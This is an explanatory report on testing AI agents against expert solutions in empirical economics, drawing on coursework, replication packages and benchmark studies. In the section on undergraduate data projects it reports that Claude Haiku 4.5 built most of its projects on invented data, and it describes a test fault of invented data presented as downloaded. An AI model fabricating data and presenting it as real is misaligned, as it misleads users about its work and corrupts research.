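# Testing AI agents on empirical research against expert solutions from coursework and published replication packages

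## What is an empirical research task, and what counts as an expert solution?

Empirical research in economics, political science and related fields uses data to estimate quantities, such as how much a tax reduces smoking or a tutoring scheme raises test scores. Much of the work is writing code that cleans a dataset, runs a statistical analysis and prints a table of numbers. AI systems can now write and run such code. To test them, researchers give them data and a task that an expert has already completed, then compare their numbers with the expert's. Some of the expert answers are model solutions that university teachers wrote for their own assignments, and others are results from published papers whose authors released their data and code.

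How much a match between the two proves depends on what goes into an analysis, and a small example shows most of it.

### From a question to an estimate

Suppose a researcher has records for eight pupils at two schools and wants to know whether after-school tutoring raises math scores. The data here are invented.

| Pupil | School | Tutored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | yes | 77 |
| 2 | North | no | 68 |
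| 3 | North | no | 70 |
| 4 | North | no | 72 |
| 5 | South | yes | 61 |
| 6 | South | yes | 63 |
| 7 | South | yes | 65 |
| 8 | South | no | 58 |

The obvious first step is to compare averages. The four tutored pupils average 66.5 and the other four average 67, a difference of −0.5. A regression arrives at the same number in a way that extends to harder cases. It fits an equation to the data, here

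*score = a + b × tutored + error*

where *tutored* is 1 for pupils who had tutoring and 0 for the rest, and *a* and *b* take whatever values bring the equation closest to the actual scores. The number *b* is the coefficient, the estimated size of the relation between tutoring and scores.

A different set of eight pupils would have produced a somewhat different coefficient. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, and here it is 4.75, nearly ten times the size of the estimate. The researcher can use the estimate and its standard error to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if tutoring made no difference. Here it is about 0.92. Social scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not take this estimate as evidence that tutoring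 does harm.

But pupils at North score higher in general, and three of the four tutored pupils go to South, so the −0.5 mixes the effect of tutoring with the difference between the schools. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a control variable, a further column in the equation, so that they compare pupils who are alike in that respect. When the control is membership of a group, such as a school, economists typically give every group its own starting level (its own *a*) and call these levels fixed effects. The tutored pupil at North scored 7 points above the average of the others there, and the tutored pupils at South averaged 5 points more than the untutored one. With school fixed effects, the regression coefficient becomes 6, with a standard error of 1.53 and a p-value of about 0.01.

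These standard errors treat the eight pupils as independent observations, which they probably are not, because pupils at one school share teachers and a timetable, and their scores tend to move together. Clustered standard errors allow for this by letting the errors of pupils in the same group be correlated. Clustering leaves the coefficient at 6 and changes only the standard error and the p-value. It usually needs dozens of groups to be reliable, so it would be useless with two schools.

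The same eight rows have now produced two estimates, −0.5 and 6. In economics, a specification is the full set of choices behind an estimate: the sample, the variables, the controls, the method and the type of standard error. Most researchers would prefer the specification with fixed effects here, but they would have to justify it with an argument about schools and pupils, since both estimates are calculated correctly.

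### Five families of methods

Much of applied economics consists of methods for estimating a causal effect when the people who received a treatment differ from those who did not. Adding control variables accounts only for differences recorded in the data. *Can AI Master Econometrics?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes its test tasks from a doctoral course in Hong Kong and from published papers, and sorts them into five families.

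The tutoring example used ordinary least squares (OLS), which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. OLS is the default method, but its coefficient on tutoring measures a causal effect only if the controls cover everything that influences both tutoring and scores.

Propensity score methods suit cases where treated and untreated people differ in many recorded ways. To study the effect of tutoring, for example, the researcher estimates each pupil's probability of receiving it from recorded traits such as age, earlier grades and family income, then compares tutored and untutored pupils with similar probabilities. Unrecorded differences, such as ambition, can still distort the result.

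Researchers use instrumental variables (IV) to deal with those unrecorded differences. They look for something that changes who gets tutoring but affects test scores only through tutoring, such as a lottery for places, and use only the variation in tutoring that comes from it. The standard calculation, two-stage least squares, runs two regressions in sequence.

Difference-in-differences, or DiD, suits a treatment that starts in some places and not in others. If North School introduced tutoring in 2024 and South School never did, the researcher subtracts the change in South's scores from the change in North's. This gives the effect of tutoring, provided that both schools' scores would have changed by the same amount without it.

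Regression discontinuity design (RDD) estimates the effect of a treatment assigned by a cut-off. If a school tutors every pupil who scored below 50 on an entry test, then pupils who scored 49 and pupils who scored 50 are nearly alike except for the tutoring, so a jump in later scores at the cut-off is an estimate of the tutoring's effect. The estimate holds only for pupils close to the cut-off.

### Where the expert answers come from

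A course's model solution contains the teacher's code and the numbers it produces. One exercise in Chen and colleagues' set is about smoking during pregnancy and birth weight. The solution estimates each mother's probability of smoking (her propensity score), drops the mothers with extreme scores, and then uses OLS to regress birth weight on smoking and the propensity score. The answer is a coefficient on smoking of −207.7 (standard error 5.5), meaning that smoking lowers birth weight by about 208 grams.

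Even this homework problem leaves some choices open. Chen and colleagues mention that the final regression may also include the mothers' other characteristics, which gives −213.0 with a standard error of 5.1. Under the written instructions, the solver drops the highest and lowest 10 percent of propensity scores, but the worked steps give the example of dropping scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. These two rules can remove quite different groups of mothers.

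Published papers supply expert answers through replication packages, which contain the data, code and instructions others need to regenerate the results. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, in its February 2026 version, requires a package to include the raw data, the cleaned data used in the analysis, every program used to clean the data and produce the results, and a README file. The README lists the data sources, the software, the expected running time, the steps to follow and which program produces which table. Authors may withhold confidential data if they document where it came from, but they must normally still publish the code. The association's data editor checks the package before the journal accepts the paper.

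The programs can be long. The 48 economics and political science packages collected in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) averaged 5,599 lines of code, most often in the statistics languages Stata or R. In *Preparing your files for verification*, the association's data editor asks authors to think of the package as a teaching tool for young graduate students from outside their field, so a package is closer to coursework than one might expect.

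Journals ask for all this because outsiders have often failed to reproduce published numbers. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) describes a 1986 attempt in which three economists sought the data and code behind 54 macroeconomics papers and reproduced two. The causes are often mundane, such as an analytical step done by hand and never recorded, a software package that has since changed, or a data file without labels (Reiss, Adler and colleagues, *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences*).

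Many papers still come without the data needed to check them. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, searched for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and obtained it for 24 percent of them. The share of sampled journals that required data sharing rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 52 percent in 2025, according to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a Western University release about the same study. A test set built from replication packages therefore draws on the papers that are easiest to check, which lean towards economics and political science.

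### Reproduction and replication

People use the word "replication" for several different activities, and the differences matter a good deal for what a test measures. Dreber and Johannesson reserve "reproducibility" for work on the original data and "replicability" for work on new data. Kohler and colleagues adopt their framework to describe what agents do. Simplified a little, it looks like this:

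| Activity | Data | Analysis | Dreber and Johannesson's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | original | the authors' own code | computational reproducibility |
| Re-implementation | original | new code, written from the paper's description | recreate reproducibility |
| Testing alternative analyses | original | different but plausible choices | robustness reproducibility |
| Replication on new data | new | the same design, or another test of the same hypothesis | direct or conceptual replicability |

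In the tutoring example, rerunning means executing the researcher's script and checking that it prints 6. Re-implementing means writing a new script from the description "we regress scores on tutoring with school fixed effects". Testing alternative analyses might mean adding last year's grades as a control or leaving out pupil 1. Replicating on new data means running the study on other pupils.

Dreber and Johannesson's "recreate" category is wider than the table suggests, since it also covers cases where the original dataset is missing and the analyst has to rebuild it from its sources, which is much harder. In Miske and colleagues' study, human analysts who had both data and code matched the published numbers exactly for 77 percent of papers. With the data but no code, they did so for 43 percent, though that figure rests on only about 22 papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset as well,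 exact matches fell to 11 percent. The 43 percent is a rough human baseline for scoring AI systems on re-implementation, because trained researchers often miss the published number too, and the paper's description may be at fault.

A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found that more than 85 percent of published claims were computationally reproducible, while 72 percent of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction under alternative analyses. The rate was lower on new data, where *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a significant result in the original direction for 49 percent of 164 papers. Those papers are a separate sample that also covers psychology, education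 and other fields, so the drop from 72 to 49 percent is only approximate. An analyst who regenerates a published coefficient has confirmed that the paper reports its own analysis accurately, but the finding may still fail on new data.

The terms used in AI papers can be misleading. Chen and colleagues call a result a "perfect replication" when the system's numbers come very close to the reference answer on the same data, which Dreber and Johannesson would call a kind of reproduction.

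### Agents and test items

The systems being tested are agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that can run code, read the results and revise their work over many steps. A language model by itself only produces text, so software called a scaffold gives it tools and a workspace and runs it in a loop. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents through many tests, defines scaffolds as the prompts, tools and control logic. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests agents on training other AI models, lists the usual tools: reading and writing files, running commands, searching files and the web, and keeping track of a long session.

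On the tutoring data, an agent's model might start by requesting the first rows of the file, which the scaffold reads and returns. The model then writes a regression script. The scaffold runs it and returns an error message because the *tutored* column contains "yes" and "no" instead of numbers. The model recodes the column and tries again, and the loop continues until the model has an answer to submit.

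An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can make a large difference. When Kohler and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, its coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 91 percent of the time in OpenCode and 75 percent of the time in mini-SWE-agent.

A test item for an AI agent has four parts: data, instructions, a hidden reference answer and a scoring rule. In Kohler and colleagues' version, the agent's workspace holds the original data, a description of the paper's methods and copies of its results tables with every number blanked out. The agent has to fill in the blanks without access to the paper or its code. The scoring rule sets the tolerance, which is the largest gap from the reference answer that still counts as correct. Chen and colleagues require a gap below 1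 percent for a perfect match and below 5 percent for a partial one. Their own alternative solution to the birth-weight exercise would meet neither standard, because its standard error differs from the reference by 8 percent.

Anthropic's guide advises that everything the scoring rule checks should be clear from the instructions, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an answer. This standard is hard to meet in empirical work. Suppose the eight-pupil example is a test item, and the hidden answer is a coefficient of 6. If the instructions ask for OLS with school fixed effects, any competent analyst will get 6. If they ask only for the effect of tutoring on scores, an agent that submits −0.5 has chosen a poor specification, but one that submits 6 may have reasoned well about the schools or may add fixed effects to every regression.

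## How was one test set built from both coursework and published papers?

Chen and colleagues asked AI systems to reproduce the answers to 18 homework exercises and 45 results from published papers. Each task requires one estimate, and the instructions specify the method, variables and controls, much as "OLS with school fixed effects" would in the tutoring example.

The study also demonstrates the researchers' own system, the Econometrics AI Agent, which combines GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, with a library of ready-made statistical functions. They released the paper in June 2025, and all scores below for their four systems date from that month. A 2026 revision adds Zigan Wang as an author, according to the citation in InferenceNet's *Data Card for Econometric AI Agent Testset*. Chen and colleagues call the agent MetricsAI in the revised abstract, which contains no scores.

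GPT-4o is several generations old, so its scores are out of date. But InferenceNet, a successor project, still uses much the same task format for 1,000 tasks.

### Homework and papers

The 18 exercises come from Applied Econometrics, a doctoral course at the University of Hong Kong, where most of the researchers work. The reference answers are the course's own solutions, written in Python. The other 45 tasks come from what Chen and colleagues describe as "randomly selected seminal articles in reputable journals", most of which have replication packages in Stata. "Randomly selected" is hard to reconcile with "seminal", since a random draw from any journal would mostly turn up papers that few people remember. Famous papers are also the most likely to be discussed in a language model's training data.

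A task is much smaller than a paper. In a typical task, the agent has to produce one coefficient from a single regression, with its standard error and p-value, whereas the agents that Kohler and colleagues tested have to fill in whole tables of results.

The paper tasks are harder than the exercises in some respects but not all. Of the 45 paper tasks, 24 use fixed effects, compared with 4 of the 18 exercises. But a larger share of the exercises involve processing the data before the analysis (13 of 18, compared with 23 of 45), perhaps because authors often publish a cleaned dataset along with the raw one. Adjusted standard errors, such as clustered ones, are common in both groups. Both groups also cover the same five families of methods, and OLS is the largest family in each.

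### The prompt, field by field

Every task uses the same template, which has fixed wording and slots for the data source, method, treatment variable, outcome, controls and any further requirements.

Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a task based on a 2008 paper by Anderson about the effect of American seat-belt laws on road deaths. The prompt doesn't explain the treatment variable, "primary". In *Seatbelts.dta*, a similar dataset on the University of Oslo's website, a variable of that name marks states with primary enforcement, where police may stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt. States passed these laws in different years, so the task calls for a staggered version of difference-in-differences. It also calls for an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year before and after a state's law.

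| Part of the prompt | Seat-belt task | Decision already made |
|---|---|---|
| Method | staggered difference-in-differences event study | how to separate the law's effect from other changes |
| Treatment | "primary" | which kind of law to study |
| Outcome | logarithm of the fatality rate | how to measure road deaths |
| Controls | none | which other traits of the states to adjust for |
| Sample | the more populous half of the states, split at the 1982 median | which states to include |
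| Event window | "see-back length" of 4, "see-forward length" of 3 | how many years around the law to examine |
| Fixed effects | state and year | which general differences to remove |
| Standard errors | clustered by state | which observations to treat as related |
| Result | coefficient on "Lag D1" | which of the yearly effects to report |
| Data | the path to one file | which data to use |
| Output | coefficient, standard error and p-value in a small text file | how to present the answer |

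The prompt therefore contains nearly the whole specification. The solver still has to open the file, find the right columns, drop the less populous states, take the logarithm, count the years before and after each law, run the regression and save three numbers. An analyst can easily get these steps wrong, but they are the work of a research assistant following a professor's exact instructions.

An economist starting from scratch on this question would spend much of their time on the choices in the table's right-hand column. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) re-examined these laws using a newer estimator, because older methods can be biased when a law's effect differs between states or changes over time. They found that primary laws are associated with a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among vehicle occupants. Their estimates for secondary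 laws, which let police penalize only drivers stopped for another reason, were smaller and varied with the choice of model.

The prompt still doesn't specify which staggered estimator to use or how to treat years outside the window. "See-back length" and "Lag D1" are not standard econometric terms and read like names from a piece of software. A solver could reasonably take "Lag D1" to mean either the year of the law or the year after it. If the names come from the researchers' own function library, the agent with that library has a clue that the other systems lack.

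Chen and colleagues argue that their agent will let students and practitioners use sophisticated methods without extensive training. But to fill in the template's slots, users must already know what an event study is and why the standard errors should allow for clustering by state, so the agent would probably mainly save them the time it takes to write the code.

### Four set-ups for one model

All four systems use GPT-4o, so differences between them come from the software around the model and the language it writes in.

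For the one-shot Python system, the researchers added "use Python language to compute the following task" to the start of the prompt and ran GPT-4o's script by hand. The one-shot Stata system works the same way, except that the researchers copied the results from Stata's log files. In both systems, GPT-4o receives no feedback on whether its script worked.

The general agent is Data Interpreter, an existing agent for data science. It breaks a job into smaller linked tasks, runs its own code and revises it when something fails.

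This error feedback matters because a one-shot script ends at its first serious mistake. In one failed Python script from the study, GPT-4o turned categories into columns of zeros and ones with a command that also renames the columns, then used the old names. An agent would have seen the error message and could have corrected the names. The specialized agent runs its code in a Jupyter kernel, a Python session that keeps the data and earlier results in memory, so it can resume from the step that failed.

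The specialized agent adds the library, which covers the same five families of methods as the test. Each function comes with a written description that Chen and colleagues call a "manual for LLMs". The agent uses the library in several steps:

1. When the agent starts up, GPT-4o reads the descriptions and summarizes each function's purpose, inputs, outputs and special requirements.
2. The agent draws up a plan from templates for common kinds of econometric study, with steps such as a check on whether treated and untreated groups were following similar trends beforehand.
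3. For the step at hand, it ranks the functions by how well their purpose fits and takes the top one.
4. GPT-4o writes the code that prepares the data and calls the function, and the function does the statistics.
5. If the code fails, GPT-4o sees the error message and revises it.

The functions for simple methods such as OLS build on established Python packages. The researchers found no suitable package for staggered event studies or some kinds of regression discontinuity, so they wrote those calculations themselves. On the seat-belt task, GPT-4o would still have to select the populous states and compute the logarithm, but not program the event study.

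Chen and colleagues claim that fixed functions eliminate hallucination within the statistical algorithms, and that the code compiler readily catches any remaining errors. The first claim is reasonable if the functions themselves are correct. The second is too optimistic, because an error message appears only when code cannot run. If GPT-4o kept the less populous states by mistake, the function would return a sound estimate for the wrong states. The general agent made a similar mistake on the smoking exercise. It set aside part of the data for testing, as machine-learning engineers do, and got half the reference effect without any error message.

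### What the four systems achieved

| | One-shot Python | One-shot Stata | General agent | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework: number of runs | 90 | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Code completed | 35.56% | 23.33% | 98.89% | 98.15% |
| Correct direction | 35.56% | 21.11% | 74.44% | 92.59% |
| Partial replication | 16.67% | 11.11% | 33.33% | 59.26% |
| Perfect replication | 12.22% | 10.00% | 28.89% | 51.85% |
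| Papers: number of runs | 225 | 180 | 135 | 135 |
| Code completed | 28.89% | 38.89% | 92.59% | 93.33% |
| Correct direction | 24.44% | 36.11% | 80.74% | 87.41% |
| Partial replication | 13.78% | 22.22% | 35.56% | 37.78% |
| Perfect replication | 8.44% | 17.78% | 14.81% | 27.41% |

"Correct direction" means that the coefficient has the same sign as the reference answer. The partial rates include the perfect ones.

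Error feedback explains why more than 90 percent of the code ran to completion for each agent, compared with 23 to 39 percent for the one-shot systems. It also explains most of the difference in how often they got the direction right. Chen and colleagues write that the one-shot systems got the direction wrong in over half of the coursework cases, but nearly all of those runs crashed and produced no direction. All 32 Python scripts that finished got the direction right.

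Finishing a run did not mean getting the right answer, though. The specialized agent finished 126 of its 135 runs on the papers, and 37 of those (29 percent) matched the reference perfectly. The general agent matched it in 20 of 125 finished runs (16 percent). The one-shot Stata scripts did best by this measure, with 32 perfect answers in 70 finished runs (46 percent). This comparison favors Stata, since a script that works on the first attempt probably belongs to an easier task. Still, error feedback let the agents replace most of the crashes with numbers that were mostly wrong, and a wrong number doesn't alert the user to a problem as a crash does.

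The library raised perfect replication from the general agent's 29 percent to 52 percent on the coursework, and from 15 to 27 percent on the papers. Partial replication rose just as clearly on the coursework, but on the papers it rose only from 48 to 51 of 135 runs. So on the papers, the library mostly turned near misses into exact matches and hardly increased the number of answers that were roughly right.

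Many of the remaining misses concern standard errors. On the papers, the specialized agent's coefficient was within 1 percent of the reference in 47 percent of runs, but its standard error was that close in only 25 percent. Its median standard-error gap was 8.82 percent, compared with 0.00 percent for the one-shot Stata scripts that finished. Statistical packages apply different small-sample corrections, so two correct programs can produce different standard errors for the same regression, and most of these reference answers were produced in Stata.

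On the coursework, the specialized agent's median gap was 0.34 percent. The other three systems all had gaps of about 2.1 percent, including the two that also wrote Python, so the choice of language cannot explain the difference. The library may follow the same conventions as the course solutions, since both come from the University of Hong Kong. In that case, some of the agent's lead on the coursework comes from those shared conventions and would not carry over to another teacher's exercises.

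Chen and colleagues define a perfect replication as one in which the coefficient, standard error and p-value all match. Yet the specialized agent has 37 perfect runs on the papers and, judging from the percentages, only 28 runs with a matching standard error. The standard-error percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs only if they exclude 7 of the 45 paper tasks and 2 of the 18 exercises. One prompt printed in the paper requires only an effect. At least nine of the 37 perfect runs therefore seem to come from tasks with no standard error to match, which are easier to get perfect.

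### Unequal numbers of runs

The paper labels the row of run counts "Number of Tasks", but its figures correspond to several attempts at each of the 18 coursework exercises and 45 tasks from published papers. On the coursework, the specialized agent had three attempts per exercise and the other systems had five. On the papers, one-shot Python had five attempts per task, one-shot Stata had four, and the two agents had three each.

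If each system attempted every task equally often, this doesn't bias the averages. It does make the specialized agent's coursework scores less certain than the others'. The small number of distinct tasks is a bigger problem. A system that fails an exercise once will often fail it again, so 54 attempts at 18 exercises give much less information than 54 separate exercises would. The specialized agent's lead of 23 percentage points in perfect coursework answers amounts to about four exercises, and its lead of 13 points on the papers amounts to about six tasks. Gaps of this size are probably not pure luck, but a different selection of papers could change them a good deal.

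### Where the text and the tables disagree

The written part of the June 2025 paper contains better figures for the specialized agent than its tables do.

| Measure | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, replication on coursework | above 66% | 59.26% partial, 51.85% perfect |
| Specialized agent, replication on papers | above 40% | 37.78% partial, 27.41% perfect |
| Control groups, replication on papers | 30% | up to 35.56% partial, 17.78% perfect |
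| Specialized agent, perfect replication on coursework | over 60% | 51.85% |
| Specialized agent, correct direction on coursework | 95% | 92.59% |
| General agent, correct direction on coursework | 78% | 74.44% |
| Specialized agent, correct direction on papers | 93% | 87.41% |

Most of these gaps are small, but the ones for replication on papers change the conclusion. In the tables, the specialized agent leads by two points in partial replication, but a reader of the introduction would think it beats the alternatives by at least ten points on published research.

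The text and tables may differ because the researchers wrote the text after a first round of runs, then added more runs and updated only the tables. Several figures in the text are consistent with a single attempt per task, since 14 of 18 exercises is 78 percent, 12 of 18 is just above 66 percent, and 42 of 45 papers is 93 percent. Either way, the tables are the better source, because their percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs and they cover all four systems in the same way.

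Other writers have since repeated both sets of figures. *Generative AI is mastering 'metrics* (2025), an economics blog post from the same month, gives the 95 percent from the study's text in one paragraph and the 51.85 percent from its tables in the next. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) cites the study for its broad finding that an econometrics agent outperforms general-purpose language models on expert-level tasks. The tables support this finding for GPT-4o, on tasks where the researchers had already chosen the specification.

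### Does the library's advantage belong to agents or to GPT-4o?

Chen and colleagues justify the library by arguing that training data contains too little econometric code for language models to master the less common methods. They list instrumental variables, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity among the methods that GPT-4o struggles with. If this is why the library helped, it should help less as models improve.

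Models have improved enormously since then. Andrews and Mikusheva (2026), in *AI in Econometric Theory*, describe asking GPT-6 Astra an open question about two-stage least squares, the standard calculation for instrumental variables. They asked how good the method is when the instruments are weak, meaning that they barely affect who gets the treatment. The two econometricians had worked on the topic together since 2019, and the model proved a result that they considered difficult. Proving a theorem is a different task from cleaning a dataset and running a regression, but such a model is very unlikely to need a manual to understand two-stage least squares.

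Newer models also benefit from error feedback. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models succeeded 79 percent of the time as chatbots that only wrote the script, and 97 percent of the time as agents that could also run and revise it. The agents cost three to five times as much. The tasks differ from those in the Hong Kong study, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the 79 percent success rate without feedback suggests that much of GPT-4o's trouble was specific to that model.

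Agents also still make the kind of error that error feedback doesn't catch. Galiani and colleagues distinguish loud failures, where the script crashes or leaves out a result, from silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value. Their agents eliminated almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. This matches the 2025 tables, where completion was nearly perfect but many of the numbers were wrong.

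Kohler and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two general-purpose scaffolds and found that the software around the model still matters, so the effect of set-up is not limited to GPT-4o. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that an agent needs a specialist library. Even the researchers' own lab, CamoAiLab, lists Codex, an OpenAI model specialized in writing code, as a strong upper-bound baseline on its leaderboard, the *Infernet Econometrics Benchmark*, although Codex writes its code in one go without revision. The lab does rank MetricsAI above ordinary language models and general-purpose agents.

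Developers continue to build such libraries, and on a larger scale. *StatsPAI* (Wang and Rozelle, 2026) is a Python package for causal inference that both people and AI agents can use. It has more than 1,100 functions, each with a structured, machine-readable description of its inputs and outputs, and it reports errors in a structured form. There is a good case for such a library even if a model could write every function itself, because an expert can check a shared function once, whereas code written afresh for each task has to be checked every time.

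The 2025 study cannot separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues write that other general models, such as LLaMA 3, also perform well in their framework, but all their reported tests use GPT-4o. Their specialized agent also has both the library and the planning templates, which the general one lacks. A cleaner experiment would run a current model in the same agent with and without the library, and include methods the library does not cover.

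## What can coursework test, and what does it leave out?

A teacher who sets a data exercise has already cleaned the data, defined the question, written a solution and judged how hard the exercise is for students at that level, which is most of the work of building a test item. Chen and colleagues could therefore use a course's own solutions as reference answers. Coursework can also supply the marks of other people who attempted the same task, which rarely come with a published paper.

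### Student marks as a baseline

Test sets seldom use those marks, and the clearest examples come from courses without data analysis. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) compares AI with students across the eight modules of a first-year program. The AI averaged 71.1 and the students 69.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 46 percent on one exam and beat 18 percent of the students. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 62 percent and beat 36 percent of them. A reader who didn't have the students' marks might think 62 percent was above average.

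*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of professional work, provides a fuller baseline. In it, 55 people built financial models on the same tasks as AI agents, with the same scoring but no time limit. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, juniors 66.0 and students 43.2, with unfinished attempts counted as zero. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 53.4, between the students and the juniors, but took 20 minutes, while people typically took more than three hours.

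### Whole projects at undergraduate standard

In data analysis, the closest thing to a student baseline comes from the University of Toronto. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) adapts an assignment for upper-year undergraduates. Each student picks a dataset from the city's open-data site, writes scripts to download, clean and test it, and then writes a short paper with figures, tables and references. Because students choose their own questions, there can be no model solution, so markers use a rubric with 17 categories worth 45 points in total.

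After the course ended, 40 students let the researchers use their projects. Two people marked each project independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Hughes and Alexander used these marks to tune an automatic grader, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, until its totals came within 10 percent of the human totals. The grader then marked the AI projects, five from each of seven models.

The models had more help than an agent normally gets. A fixed pipeline led them through nine steps, from choosing a dataset to writing the README, and returned the error message when a script failed. They also chose from three datasets rather than searching the whole site, because they often struggled to find a suitable one.

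| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59% |
| Llama 4 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |

GPT-4o, the model behind all four systems in the Hong Kong study, did worst by a wide margin. Most models got nearly full marks for their titles. They lost more marks on abstracts, on citations and on explaining measurement, which is how something in the world becomes an entry in the dataset.

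Hughes and Alexander conclude that the best models are about as good as a good undergraduate, because 80 percent is the boundary between a B+ and an A−. But that boundary doesn't show how students scored on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the 40 student projects an average of 25.4 points out of 45, or 56 percent, and it scored Claude Opus 4.6 almost 30 percentage points higher. Some of that gap may come from a bias in the marker toward text written by models.

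Models' marks are hard to compare with teachers' marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven untuned models mark 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. All seven were harsher on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 was 41 points harsher but ranked the projects in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.74). In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) similarly found that 18 models marking work from an introductory programming course agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the teachers.

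The February scores are already out of date. Alexander gave newer models a similar assignment and let them work as agents, with 40 minutes and up to 60 tool calls for the first version. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 92 percent on that version and 95 percent after two rounds of feedback, so the assignment hardly separates the best models any more, though it still identifies weak ones. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7 percent on the first version, mainly because 15 of its 21 projects used invented data, which scores zero under the rubric.

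### Problems from the statistics curriculum

Other researchers have built larger sets out of shorter problems. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 404 questions with fixed answers and 30 open tasks from modeling competitions. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 207 tasks written for upper-year undergraduates and master's students. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,817 problems from textbooks, exams and courses, plus 2,374 proof tasks based on journal articles. All three compare AI models only with one another.

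| Test set | Does the model work with data? | Reference | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and Alexander | yes, including download and cleaning | a rubric | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, fixed answers | in 198 of 404 questions | the source's answer, or the output of a statistical function | direct matching, or a model for answers in words |
| Zhu and colleagues, open tasks | yes | a rubric | Gemini 3 Pro |
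| Song and colleagues | no, it reads a description and writes code | SAS code that the researchers had tested | nine human experts |
| Lu and colleagues | no, the problems are text only | a worked answer | exact matching for multiple choice, GPT-5 for the rest |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the data questions in StatABench, though they look like coursework. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a statistical function, usually with a dataset, and asked for questions that a single call to the function would answer. A solver has to work out which of 35 functions the question came from and supply the right inputs. GPT-5.1 got 68.6 percent of all the fixed-answer questions right. DeepSeek-V3 failed 38 data questions that another model solved, and in half of them it called the wrong function or none at all. Its score on the data questions rose from 54 to 85 percent when it ran in a stronger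 scaffold.

The tasks in StatLLM are closer to an ordinary problem sheet. In one, the model is given a description of data on men in a fitness course and must use forward selection, which adds predictors to a regression one at a time, with oxygen intake as the outcome. The solution is a single SAS procedure a few lines long. Song and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so their ratings are mainly of historical interest, but their result about marking is still relevant. They tried to replace the human experts with standard measures of text similarity between each model's code and the reference code. On held-out examples, the best of these measures correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores. This is unsurprising, since two programs can run the same regression and share few words.

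StatEval measures knowledge of statistics more than the ability to analyze data. On a sample of 1,300 curriculum problems, GPT-5 scored 87 percent at undergraduate level and 79 percent at graduate level, with GPT-5 itself as the marker. All the other models also did worse on the graduate problems, so what teachers consider harder was also harder for AI. But AI can also fail at tasks that are easy for students. In the Toronto projects, Gemini 3 Pro got no marks for cross-referencing its figures and tables, which students can do by copying an example.

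### A single number or a rubric

Marking by a single number gives full credit for the teacher's answer however the agent reached it, and no credit for careful work with a slip in the last step. It takes little effort and leaves little room for opinion, if the marking program can find the number. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran an agent on 153 data questions with one numerical answer each. A human check found 72 correct answers. A strict program that took the last number in the agent's output as its answer recognized only 19 of them, while a language model recognized 70.

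A rubric can credit qualities that no single number captures, such as clear figures, documented code and a sensible discussion. But the marks may have little to do with whether the results are right. The rubric used by Hughes and Alexander, for example, has no category for correct results. Its ten points for "analysis" cover the explanation of measurement, the description of the data and the discussion. The rubric gives two points for explaining measurement and one for avoiding words such as "crucial".

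Alexander tested how much this matters by planting faults, one at a time, in a project that the seven models had given an average of 95 percent.

| Planted fault | Average mark |
|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| invented data, described as downloaded | 14% |
| the analysis omits an adjustment that the paper describes | 90% |
| the headline result is wrong | 92% |
| the tests check nothing | 92% |
| the paper names the wrong data source | 93% |
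| the paper promises a causal effect but estimates an association | 93% |
| a reference to a table is broken | 95% |

Only the invented data lowered the project's score much, because work with invented data gets zero. A wrong headline result lowered it by three points. Comparing the result with a reference number would have caught that error immediately but missed the unsupported causal claim, because the number would be the same with or without the claim.

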